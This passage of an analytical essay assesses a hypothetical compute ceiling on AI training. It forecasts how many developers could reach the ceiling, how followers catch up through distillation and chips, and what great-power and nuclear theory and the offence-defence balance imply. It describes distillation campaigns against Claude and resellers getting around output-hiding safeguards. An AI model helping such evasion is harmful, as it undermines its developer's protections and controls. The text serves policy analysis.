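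A ceiling turns the moving threshold into a fixed one. If no run may exceed 10^26 FLOP, every model above 10^25 is permanently within a factor of ten of the largest, and the relevant forecast becomes 165 models by the end of 2028, with the number growing every year. The number could be higher, because companies that would have trained larger models could spend the same compute on several permitted ones. It could also be lower, because part of the projected growth comes from data centres that AI companies pay for with fast-growing revenue, which a ceiling might reduce.

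Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts fell within their ranges. This is a weak test, because they had used those years to build the forecast. Their database also leaves out many less notable models, so the medians are probably too low. An important unknown is how much of each year's training compute goes into the largest run. The share was 46% in 2020 and 15% in 2022. A year's compute is enough for two runs of the largest size at 46%, and six at 15%.

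There would also be fewer developers than models. If each developer had released five to ten of the 165 models, there would be about 17 to 33 developers. At least the upper end of that range would be enough for the "dozens" in Plan A, but some of those developers would have only a tenth of the permitted compute.

### What followers gain from the leaders

A company that trails a few months behind another can benefit from drafting, much as a cyclist meets less wind by riding close behind another. The company can copy ideas that already work, buy training data after the price has fallen, steal secrets, or train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Lifland and colleagues expect followers to slow down if the leader halts. How much they would slow depends on the size of these gains.

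ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese companies were six to seven months behind with drafting and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. The larger figure relies on work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that the top American companies have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Past experience suggests that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This fits the other figures, because if two fourfold increases in compute are worth 13 months, one is worth 6.5.

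Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It considers whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference, and finds little reason to expect a poor developer to innovate faster than a rich one, which can run more experiments and pay for better researchers. Copying ideas helps more. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less training compute. But the leader can copy ideas too, and a follower that learns of a new method on the day of release may still need three months to train a model with it.

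Distillation is the most promising way for followers to catch up, but it works better for some skills than others. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on outputs from its R1 model. R1 solved 97.3% of problems on a mathematics benchmark, and one much smaller model solved 92.8%. On hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and the same smaller model scored only 49.1%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed to match the full range of a leader's abilities severalfold, but not tenfold.

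Nobody has directly measured how much distillation helps. The Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies clearly value the practice. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. They may have used the outputs to train their models, clean other data, or grade their own models' answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, judging the impact of the reported campaigns to be "very mixed" and DeepSeek's part in them quite small.

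Even if the estimate of 6.5 months is right, followers would not necessarily stop when the leader did, because they could keep learning from the leader's last model. They would gain less and less from that model as they approached its level, and beyond it they would have to rely on their own work. Drafting would therefore affect how quickly they caught up more than whether they did.

If the followers' own resources carry them forward at the leaders' old pace, the figures above give a rough estimate of how long catching up would take. Followers would draw level with a leader whose capability had frozen in 6.5 months if drafting kept its full value until the end, and in 13 months if it stopped helping immediately. Under a compute ceiling, however, the leader can still improve its methods. A threefold improvement each year would give it about five months of progress at the old pace, so the followers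 would gain only about seven months on it per year.

| What limits the leader | Followers' compute keeps growing | Followers' compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability | 6.5–13 months | 15–30 months |
| Fixed training compute | 11–23 months | They never draw level |

The calculation assumes that leaders and followers improve their methods at the same rate. Convergence then depends heavily on chips. In the bottom-right case, followers cannot buy or rent any more compute, and the gap stays the same. Unreleased models could add a couple of months or more to the gap.

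ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think. This is reasonable for a short slowdown, especially if companies only delay releases. If American companies withheld each model for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from. But a ceiling may have to last for years, and a delay of several months doesn't preserve a lead for that long.

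### Advantages that a training limit leaves in place

A leader at the ceiling can still use its spare chips for experiments, which already take up most of AI companies' compute. Epoch AI notes that even MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy many ideas, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Barnett's results suggest that small experiments often suffice, so the leader's research advantage may be smaller than its advantage in chips. Some discoveries, such as the transformer, also help bigger models more, but a ceiling would stop the leader from using them at a scale that followers couldn't eventually reach.

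Post-training, in which developers refine a model after pre-training, is harder to judge, and Barnett's study leaves it out. Followers can distil good examples for this stage, but strong reasoning usually also requires the model to do a lot of trial and error on practice tasks, which are expensive. ChinaTalk observes that sellers often offer the same tasks to other companies months later for much less. A follower might save a lot of money by waiting to buy them, as long as a leader was paying for new ones.

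Leaders could also spend more compute when people use their models, letting them reason for longer or make several attempts. Gains on ordinary benchmarks eventually level off, and Fogelson and colleagues report sharply diminishing returns so far on METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. More compute would still let leaders run many more copies of their models. If those copies did much of their research, leaders might pull ahead again in methods. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered this effect at most noticeable but expected it to grow within a few years.

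Companies at a ceiling could no longer beat rivals by training larger models, so unless a rule like Plan A's forced them to publish, they might guard their methods more closely than they do now. Followers would then have to find many improvements themselves. A shortage of chips helps somewhat by pushing them to look. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan said efficiency was much more central to research at Chinese companies than at American ones, largely because the Chinese companies have fewer chips. But rivals can copy the efficiency techniques that followers develop, especially from open models.

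### The restrictions of late 2026

Chinese companies depend heavily on foreign compute. 80,000 Hours reports that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and that the biggest channel is renting chips in other countries, which it describes as legal. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce has since tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies, and that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity. Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips.

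American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers obtain 90% to 99% less data, and OpenAI says testers now recover hidden reasoning in less than 1% of attempts, down from 54%. Both companies have an interest in reporting success, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

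Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills better than others. In agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps, the customer has to see the code and most of the model's actions. A follower can record these, run tests to find out which code works, and train on the results. MiniMax directed its campaign at agentic coding, where Chinese models have also come closest to the leaders. The Next Web reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global agentic coding ranking in mid-2026.

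Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The Institute for Progress expects a lead close to 12 months from compute alone. A 24-month lead would require the compute gap to widen, which could happen if the rental rules hold and Chinese chip production grows slowly. Anthropic sells AI models and has long argued for tighter controls, so its estimate deserves some caution. It is also too early to check the estimate against new models, because the ones Chinese companies released in late 2026 may depend heavily on chips and data obtained earlier.

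### How many, how soon and at what

About a dozen companies seem able to catch up within about two years of a ceiling. They include the leading American developers and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, which already have the staff and methods. Two or three dozen could catch up by the end of the decade if the ceiling is near 10^26 FLOP and newcomers can buy chips. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, many more could reach it almost immediately. Far fewer would catch up if the ceiling were well above today's largest runs or if chip controls kept most followers' compute from growing.

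A fair central estimate seems to be that the strongest followers would catch up in one to two years under a fixed compute ceiling, and in about a year under a fixed limit on capability. Effective chip controls would lengthen these times considerably, and under a compute ceiling they could keep followers from ever catching up. Stopping distillation alone would probably add less than a year. These estimates all depend on the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into months, which assumes that past trends continue.

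Followers would probably catch up first in skills with answers that computers can check, such as mathematics and programming, because they can easily collect good examples and test their models. They would take longer to match the leaders' breadth of knowledge and their reliability on long tasks without supervision. Chinese models still lag on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, though CNAS cautions that their makers may have put their limited resources elsewhere. Agentic coding is the most important of the early skills, since AI research consists largely of writing software. A follower that matched the leader in agentic coding could use its own models to close the remaining gaps.

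## What the study of states says about the number of powers and war

If a dozen or more developers reach the same compute ceiling, the nearest precedent for how they might treat one another is the behaviour of great powers. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether war is more likely with one great power, two or several. Their theories conflict, and all concern states with armies and territory, so applying them to companies takes some care.

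Part of the disagreement is about what "stability" means. *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defines it as the probability that no nation becomes dominant, most nations survive and no large-scale war breaks out. Nuno Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured* that other writers have used the word for durability, peace or both, and that Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of bipolarity, admitted to having confused the two. Parity among AI developers could likewise be peaceful but brief, or last for decades with much conflict.

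### Many rivals and divided attention

Deutsch and Singer expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers towards several. With two powers, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, and each comes to see the other as the enemy. With several, a state's opponent on one issue may be its ally on the next, and neutral states can mediate. The number of possible two-way relationships, n(n − 1)/2 for n powers, also grows much faster than the number of powers.

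They also argued that as the number of powers grows, each state has less attention for any one rival. In a system of n states, a state that divides its attention equally gives each of the others a share of 1/(n − 1).

| Powers | Pairs | Attention each gives to each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 435 | 3.4% |

On this argument, a conflict can escalate only if it takes up some minimum share of a government's attention. With thirty powers that each divided their attention evenly among the others, no pair would reach a minimum of 10%. But governments don't divide their attention evenly, and adding powers creates more possible conflicts even as it reduces the attention available for each. If the danger in each pair is proportional to the attention it receives, total danger is 15 times as high with thirty powers as with two. If it is proportional to the product of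 the two sides' attention, total danger is about half as high. The effect of adding powers therefore depends on how attention turns into conflict.

The argument has a similar weakness with arms races. In Lewis Fry Richardson's model, which Deutsch and Singer drew on, each state arms in response to its rival's weapons and slows down as its own costs rise. A state that divides its attention among 29 rivals responds only a twenty-ninth as strongly to each. If all 29 are arming at once, however, those responses add up to what they were with a single rival. Divided attention might therefore slow a race between two AI developers but do little to slow one that all developers have joined.

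Deutsch and Singer were more cautious than some later users of their theory. In a footnote, they set aside any radical change in the number or effectiveness of weapons, which is what people fear from AI. They also thought that balance-of-power systems tend to destroy themselves in the long run as members disappear, and cited the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They hoped that a more multipolar world would gain time if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But a compute ceiling that brought AI developers level would increase both the number of powers and the number of holders of the dangerous technology.

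### Why two powers might be safer

Waltz argued in a 1964 article, and again in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), that two powers are safer than several. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* summarises the case. The United States and the Soviet Union could each have retaliated after a nuclear attack, which deterred both from starting one, and each was strong enough to restrain its own allies. The United States restrained Britain and France in 1956, when they seized the Suez Canal. Waltz also thought divided attention was dangerous, because a government with many rivals is more likely to misjudge one of them.

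A power that depends on its allies has more trouble restraining them. In 1914 Germany felt surrounded and had only one European ally, Austria-Hungary, so it backed Austrian demands on Serbia that led to a general war. Wayman sees the same pattern in the war between Athens and Sparta. Athens couldn't let Corinth capture the navy of its friend Corcyra, and Sparta couldn't accept Corinth's defeat, so a quarrel between two lesser states drew in both leading powers.

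Even when several states want to restrain an aggressor, each would prefer that another did it. Suppose any one of n states could stop an aggressor alone, with losses equal to half of what it would gain by doing so. If the states cannot coordinate, and each acts with whatever probability leaves the others indifferent between acting and waiting, the chance that nobody acts is 0.5^(n/(n − 1)). This is 25% with two states, 42% with five and 49% with thirty. Most of the increase comes with the first few added states, so the chance is only slightly higher with thirty states than with ten. An agreement that assigned the duty to particular states in advance would largely remove the problem.

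### One leader, or a challenger catching up

The fall of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only superpower, and many scholars expected other states to combine against it. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one superpower was peaceful and durable. The American lead was so large that no likely coalition could match it, and alliances produce power less efficiently than a single state does. Oceans also separated the United States from the other great powers, whereas past coalitions had formed mostly against land powers in the middle of a continent, such as France and Germany. In Wohlforth's view, the main threat was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

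His argument is the best precedent for keeping one careful AI leader ahead, but two of its premises fit AI poorly. The American lead in 1999 was large and slow to erode, whereas a lead in AI models lasts for months. Distance also does little to reassure other countries about a model that can act anywhere over a network. In addition, Monteiro disputes that unipolarity was peaceful. Within about a dozen years of the Soviet collapse, the United States had fought Serbia, the Taliban government of Afghanistan and Iraq, none of which had a great power willing to fight for it. Countries without strong AI might be in a similar position if one developer or alliance led by a wide margin.

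Under power-transition theory, too, having a clear leader is safe, and the danger comes while a challenger is catching up. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler compared the strongest powers between 1860 and 1975, measuring strength by national output. They found no wars in the ten cases where either one side was clearly stronger or the two were about equal and neither was overtaking the other. War followed in five of the ten cases where the sides were about equal and one was overtaking the other.

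This theory's finding depends on overtaking, so it counts less heavily against convergence than it might seem to. Under a fixed compute ceiling that everyone obeys, a follower can at most match the leader's training compute, which resembles the cases of parity that stayed peaceful. But better methods could still let the follower pull ahead, and a successful breakout would be the most sudden form of overtaking. The theory therefore implies that parity under a ceiling is fairly safe while the ceiling holds and very dangerous when it fails. However, the evidence is limited to twenty cases, and the world wars strongly influence the result.

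### When benefits lag behind power

Powell (1996) offered a way to resolve the disagreement over whether an even balance of power or a dominant state better prevents war. In his model, war is least likely when each state's share of the benefits, such as territory, matches its share of power. Either an even or an uneven balance is therefore safe if the benefits are divided in the same proportions as power. The probability of war generally rises as the mismatch grows.

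A simplified example shows why states don't simply remove the difference by negotiating. Two states are equally strong, but the challenger holds only 20% of the territory. War would give each an even chance of taking everything. It would cost the challenger either 10% or 30% of the territory's value, and only the challenger knows which. If its costs are low, it expects a war to leave it with 40% on average, after costs, and will fight if offered less. If they are high, it expects 20% and will accept the share it already has.

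The other state can be certain of avoiding war by conceding another 20%, which leaves it with 60%. If it concedes nothing, it keeps 80% when the challenger's costs are high. When they are low, there is a war, which is worth 40% to the other state after subtracting its own cost of 10%. Conceding nothing is therefore better if it thinks high costs are more likely than low ones, so it may knowingly accept an almost 50% chance of war. If each state had begun with half the territory, neither would have wanted to fight, whatever the challenger's costs.

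Under a compute ceiling, the benefits would include shares of the world's chips, revenue from AI and votes on when to raise the limit. Followers gain power as they catch up with the leaders, so if a treaty fixes the division of benefits on the day of signing, the mismatch between power and benefits grows. This seems the most useful result in the literature for anyone designing a ceiling, because negotiators can adjust votes and chip quotas more easily than the number of developers. They could, for example, agree to revise the shares every two years. A plan that keeps a few leaders ahead would also need to give the others benefits in proportion to what they could otherwise take.

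Powell's states bargain in pairs. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, finds that adding a third bargainer can produce war even when everyone is well informed and able to keep promises. Under those two conditions, a pair of states should always find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Part of the reason may be that any two of the three can join forces against the other. In a simple illustration, three equal powers divide a prize, and any two can defeat the third and split whatever the war leaves intact. For a division to hold, every pair must already have at least as much as it could win by fighting. Adding up that condition over the three pairs shows that no division can satisfy it unless war would destroy at least a third of the prize. With five powers and coalitions of three, the threshold rises to 40%. This illustration is simpler than Gallop's model, and it assumes that a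 majority can overpower a minority, which is doubtful when the minority has nuclear weapons.

### The statistical record

Data on past wars have not settled whether parity among the great powers or a strong leader makes war less likely. In the best-known early test, published in 1972, J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey estimated each great power's share of population, industry and military strength at intervals of about five years from 1820. They measured how unequal the shares were and compared this with the amount of war over the following years. Inequality went with more war in the nineteenth century and with less in the twentieth.

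Wayman thought earlier scholars had confused the concentration of power with the division of states into hostile blocs. He measured both among the great powers at five-year intervals from 1815 to 1965 and found almost no correlation between them (0.01). During the Second World War, for example, power was spread among several states, but nearly all of them belonged to one of two camps. By the early 1970s, two states held most of the power, while the camps around them had loosened.

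Wayman measured the concentration of power, calling a period bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of all great-power capabilities. The remaining, multipolar periods made up 34% of the time and saw 27% of the wars, which is not a significant difference. But three-quarters of the wars in multipolar periods were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of those in bipolar periods. This pattern weakens somewhat with other cutoffs for war size or bipolarity.

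The results for blocs again differ by century. In the twentieth century, war tended to decline when alliances became looser (a correlation of −0.56 between changes in the two), which supports Deutsch and Singer's point about cross-cutting ties. In the nineteenth, looser alliances tended to come before more war. Wayman suggests that rising hostility may have led nineteenth-century states to leave their blocs to keep their options open, so that the danger of war loosened the alliances, rather than looser alliances leading to war. He had no good measure of hostility to test this.

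One of his criticisms applies directly to counts of AI developers. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had counted the possible relationships among blocs with the formula n(n − 1)/2, which treats blocs of every size alike, and found that more relationships went with more war in the twentieth century. In 1960 one of his eleven blocs consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Including it raised the count from 45 to 55, as much as including NATO did. Many of the 435 pairs among thirty AI developers would matter about as little as Finland and Mongolia.

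Better statistics probably wouldn't help much. The great powers numbered between four and eight, the period contains only about 30 five-year intervals, and two wars account for much of the fighting. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* explains that scholars agree polarity involves counting great powers, but disagree about what else it means and how to measure it. Erik Gartzke raises a deeper problem in *War Is in the Error Term*. If states fight because they are uncertain about each other, they could avoid a war by using the same information an observer would use to predict it. The outbreak of war would then be partly random. At most, the record supports the weak claim that a larger number of powers hasn't clearly made wars more frequent, but that the wars that broke out among several near-equals were often very large.

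### The spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons divided scholars who had previously agreed. According to *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966), traditional theory held that several powers are more stable than two, while arms-control theory treated each additional nuclear power as a direct threat. The dispute about AI convergence is much the same.

Waltz and Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, had the classic debate on proliferation in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz thought a slow spread would probably make the world safer, because a state that might lose even a few cities has a strong reason not to attack, and leaders don't need to be especially wise to see this. Sagan replied that large organisations manage the weapons and make mistakes that a rational leader would not. Officers may favour a preventive war, fail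 to protect weapons from attack, or follow routines that make no sense in a crisis. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from California because the test was on the schedule.

Waltz's argument covers only part of the danger from AI. It relies on deterrence, which works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. A government considering an AI attack on another government may meet both conditions, but deterrence cannot prevent an accident in training, and an anonymous customer who misuses a model may not fear retaliation. Sagan's argument applies better to AI, because AI developers are also organisations with routines, deadlines and suppliers. The test incidents of 2026, which began with one supplier's faulty settings, resemble what he describes.

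Robert Rauchhaus tested the debate statistically in 2009, using data on pairs of states from 1885 to 2000. When both states in a pair had nuclear weapons, war was far less likely, though minor clashes were more common. When only one had them, both clashes and wars were more likely. The results appeared to support Waltz on major war and to show that parity was safer than a nuclear monopoly.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged the result in 2015, pointing out that it implied an implausible figure: two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Standard methods can produce such estimates when an event almost never occurs in one group, because nothing then limits the size of the estimated effect. Using methods suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the likelihood of war between nuclear pairs and other pairs. India and Pakistan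 also fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

Peace among a few nuclear states is very weak evidence about whether thirty could live together. If 20 pairs of nuclear states each went 30 years without a war, there would be 600 pair-years of peace. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is still consistent with an annual risk of war as high as about 0.5% for each pair. At that risk, a single pair of rivals would fight about once every 200 years, but the 435 pairs among thirty powers would fight about two wars a year.

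Bell and Miller found that minor conflict is more common when only one state in a pair has nuclear weapons. They attribute this to the new nuclear state's wider ambitions, since it enters disputes with countries it previously ignored. This weighs modestly against keeping a few AI leaders ahead, because even a careful leader may acquire new interests along with its abilities.

### Thirty companies and two governments

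The number of powers under a ceiling depends on whether one counts states or companies. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes the AI world as bipolar. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three, and the United States and China also have most of the world's AI computing power. A ceiling might add dozens of companies without adding a third power.

Suppose thirty equally strong companies have reached the compute ceiling, twenty of them American and ten Chinese. On Wayman's measure, the two strongest companies hold less than 7% of the total, which is about as multipolar as a system can be. If one counts governments instead of companies, the top two hold everything. Of the 435 possible pairs of companies, 235 are within one country, where courts and regulators can settle disputes, and 200 consist of an American company and a Chinese one.

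Whether to count companies or governments depends on the harm in question. Companies in a dispute may sue, cut prices or buy each other, but war and military coercion are carried out by governments. For those dangers, thirty companies in two countries probably form a bipolar system. For accidents and misuse, each company adds its own chance of failure, whoever governs it. It is therefore consistent to believe that thirty companies are much more likely than three to cause accidents but hardly more likely to cause war. Much of the disagreement between people who fear proliferation and people who want parity may come from using the same count for both kinds of harm.

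The bipolar picture depends on the assumption that governments control their companies. Segal thinks it is unclear whether this is true in the United States, where private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weak state off from their models in a dispute over tax. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk even though its model was supporting American operations in Iran. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls China's companies. An American president may find it harder than a Chinese one to promise that every company at home will respect a ceiling.

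The history of alliances suggests that parity among AI companies within a country makes it easier for the government to enforce its rules, whatever effect parity between countries has. Supporters of convergence could make more of this advantage. Germany could not restrain Austria-Hungary in 1914 because it had no other European ally, while the United States could restrain Britain and France in 1956 because it did not depend on them. A government with one indispensable AI company is in Germany's position. If that company breaks the rules, the government may have to protect it or fall behind a rival. A government with twenty interchangeable companies can shut down the offender and buy from the others.

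The theory of cross-cutting ties is less encouraging for AI. American AI companies invest in one another, share suppliers and hire one another's staff, but these ties are mostly within the American camp. One of the strongest links between the American and Chinese camps is China's use of American chips, which the US government is trying to restrict. Convergence could therefore produce many developers in two hostile blocs. In Wayman's twentieth-century data, the tightening of blocs was associated with more war.

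In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" in which leading companies would be members alongside leading states. Members would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe think ordinary arms control would fail because the two are often identical, and inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Companies would join for access to government contracts and to markets closed to outsiders. But cartels usually work best with few members, so convergence might make this one harder to hold together. If more companies shared the market, each would have less to lose from the cartel's collapse.

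Counting the states that have frontier models can also give the wrong number of major powers. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate that European companies are only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. A ceiling could close that gap within a year or two and leave Europe's much larger gap in computing power unchanged. Europe would then have models as good as anyone's without becoming a third pole.

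### Fast shifts and copied models

A change in power is most dangerous when it happens too quickly for states to adjust their bargain. James Fearon described this commitment problem in a 1995 article on why rational states fight. A declining state may attack because its rising rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later.

Suppose two states have a dispute worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. The leader has a 75% chance of winning today but only 50% next year, so fighting is worth 65 to it now and 40 next year. If it waits, its rival will need to offer it only 40. The rival could promise more, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. It could also pay the leader now, but suppose it can spare at most 5 a year. The leader therefore attacks, although both would be better off with an enforceable promise. If the leader's chance of winning instead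 fell by 5 percentage points a year for five years, each annual payment would make up for that year's decline, and the leader would gain nothing by attacking.

AI could speed up such a shift. If AI systems made progress ten times as fast, a change that would have taken five years would take six months, leaving hardly any time for payments or new treaties. A ceiling of some kind would limit the pace of progress and therefore how fast power can shift, which is probably the strongest argument for one that international relations theory offers. But a ceiling also causes a shift of its own as followers approach the leader. If the strongest followers need one to two years to catch up, the leader can predict when its advantage in models will disappear. The American advantage in chips would soften this shift.

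Leaders' beliefs may matter as much as the facts. Karl Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a state could attack because it fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, even if the weapon is a fantasy. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long, ambiguous period before very powerful AI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. A ceiling would lengthen that period, but inspections and published research would make it less ambiguous, so her argument counts mostly against a ceiling with poor monitoring. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers speed itself a danger because it leads developers to cut corners on safety and security.

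Fearon's own chapter gives a reason to think AI will raise the risk of war less than the commitment problem suggests. He argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to one another even with AI. To disarm an opponent, an attacker would need a very complicated operation to work the first time, without a realistic test, against a defender who can use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the United States and China have less reason to fight over a shift in AI power, because it would not threaten either country's survival. Negele and colleagues think that AI able to do most human cognitive work could fundamentally alter the distribution of military power. Both claims could be true if the change mostly affected countries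 without nuclear weapons, which would have the most to fear from a leading power with no equals.

Copying has no good parallel in the older theories. A state cannot duplicate its rival's army overnight, but a thief who obtains a model's weights has the whole model and needs only enough chips to run it. Copying could help restore a balance. If one developer broke out, others might steal its new model within weeks, and the prospect of theft would reduce the reward for breaking out. But copying also means that the number of developers does not limit the number of holders. Even if thirty companies all kept to the ceiling, a single leak could put one of their models in the hands of thousands of people.

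Deterrence, alliances and bargains over territory all require actors who own something and expect to keep dealing with one another. A small group with a stolen model may have no property to lose and no interest in a settlement. Fearon thinks the main threat from very capable AI comes from individuals and small groups that could build biological or chemical weapons or run campaigns to turn a society against itself. Changing the number of great powers would do little to deter them.

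## Who gains when many hold similar models: attackers or defenders?

Parity among developers is safer if their models help defenders more than attackers. Which side gains more may differ between a war, a hacked company and an engineered virus, because one more holder of a similar model affects attack and defence differently in each case.

### The security dilemma

States that want only to keep what they have can still frighten one another into war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that this happens because many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its sea lanes open, but the same ships could threaten Germany's trade and colonies.

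The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. Suppose each state can offset an extra dollar of its rival's forces with 50 cents of its own. If the rival adds $100 million, the state adds $50 million, the rival responds with $25 million, and the race ends after about $200 million in total spending. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50, each response is larger than the last and the race doesn't end on its own. When offence has the advantage, the side that strikes first can also benefit, so a state that expects war has a reason to start it.

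It also matters whether states can tell offensive and defensive weapons apart. Forts and fixed guns are clearly defensive because they cannot advance. A state that relies on them can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, while one that buys mobile heavy artillery gives some warning of its plans. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
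|---|---|---|
| States cannot tell them apart | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but states may all be able to feel secure |
| States can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and comes with warning | Doubly stable |

Leaders act on their beliefs about these variables, which can be wrong. In 1914 they thought attackers had a great advantage and hurried to mobilise, although trenches and machine guns favoured defenders.

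AI models mostly belong in the top row, because skill at finding software flaws helps both intruders and defenders, and an inspector could not tell which use a model's holder intended. Many other protective measures, such as backups, a hospital network with no internet connection and a stockpile of masks, are clearly defensive and threaten nobody. A government can therefore use them to make its country safer without alarming others, even while the purpose of its models remains ambiguous.

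States can also be fairly secure without being able to stop an attack. Jervis treats mutual nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because a state that strikes first gains nothing and expects to be destroyed in return. AI powers of similar strength might restrain each other in this way. But deterrence only works against an identifiable attacker with something to lose. Governments of equal strength would therefore still need defences that can stop attacks by anonymous groups or by people running downloaded models on private machines.

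A shift towards defence does not always help states, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, but they do worse when offence has a moderate advantage than when it has a large one. With a moderate offensive advantage, they spend heavily on arms to deter attack, and the wars that still break out are large. If attack is very easy to begin with, a modest improvement in defence could therefore leave both states worse off.

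### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Better AI tools make both attackers and defenders more productive, which may shift the balance between them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks, and finds that in both, extra effort by the two sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In an invasion, for example, the attacker can concentrate its forces on a gap in the defender's line until the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border.

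Their cyber model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers and users. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the two sides search for them independently. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A flaws on average, and the defender enough to find D. The expected number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N.

In a system with ten flaws, if the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker expects to have 0.9 zero-days, because the defender has probably found a different flaw. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5. The number falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten.

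Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone who wants to repair the system as a single defender. A small extension of their model shows what more holders might do. Suppose each holder of a model has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. On one side, k holders attack, and on the other, k holders look for flaws to repair and share what they find. Out of ten flaws, the average number that at least one attacker finds and every defender misses is

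10 × (1 − 0.9^k) × 0.9^k.

| Holders on each side | Flaws open to attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.4 |

Adding holders equally to both sides helps the attackers until each side has about seven, and helps the defenders after that. But defenders will probably outnumber attackers, since most companies would rather protect software than attack it. With three attackers and 27 defenders, the average is only about 0.16.

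Having similar models might help defenders further, because such models probably find similar flaws. If every model found exactly the same flaws, attackers would discover nothing that defenders had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same flaws.

But their model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, and that a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. In reality, someone has to write, test and install the repair. If an attacker and a defender with equally good models find the same flaw at the same time, the attacker can exploit it until every machine has the repair. When both sides have similar models, repairing flaws quickly would therefore matter more than being good at finding them, which would put a hospital with old equipment and two technicians at a disadvantage.

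### Tests of AI attacks on networks

The best public evidence on AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model gets through an attack without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack across about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

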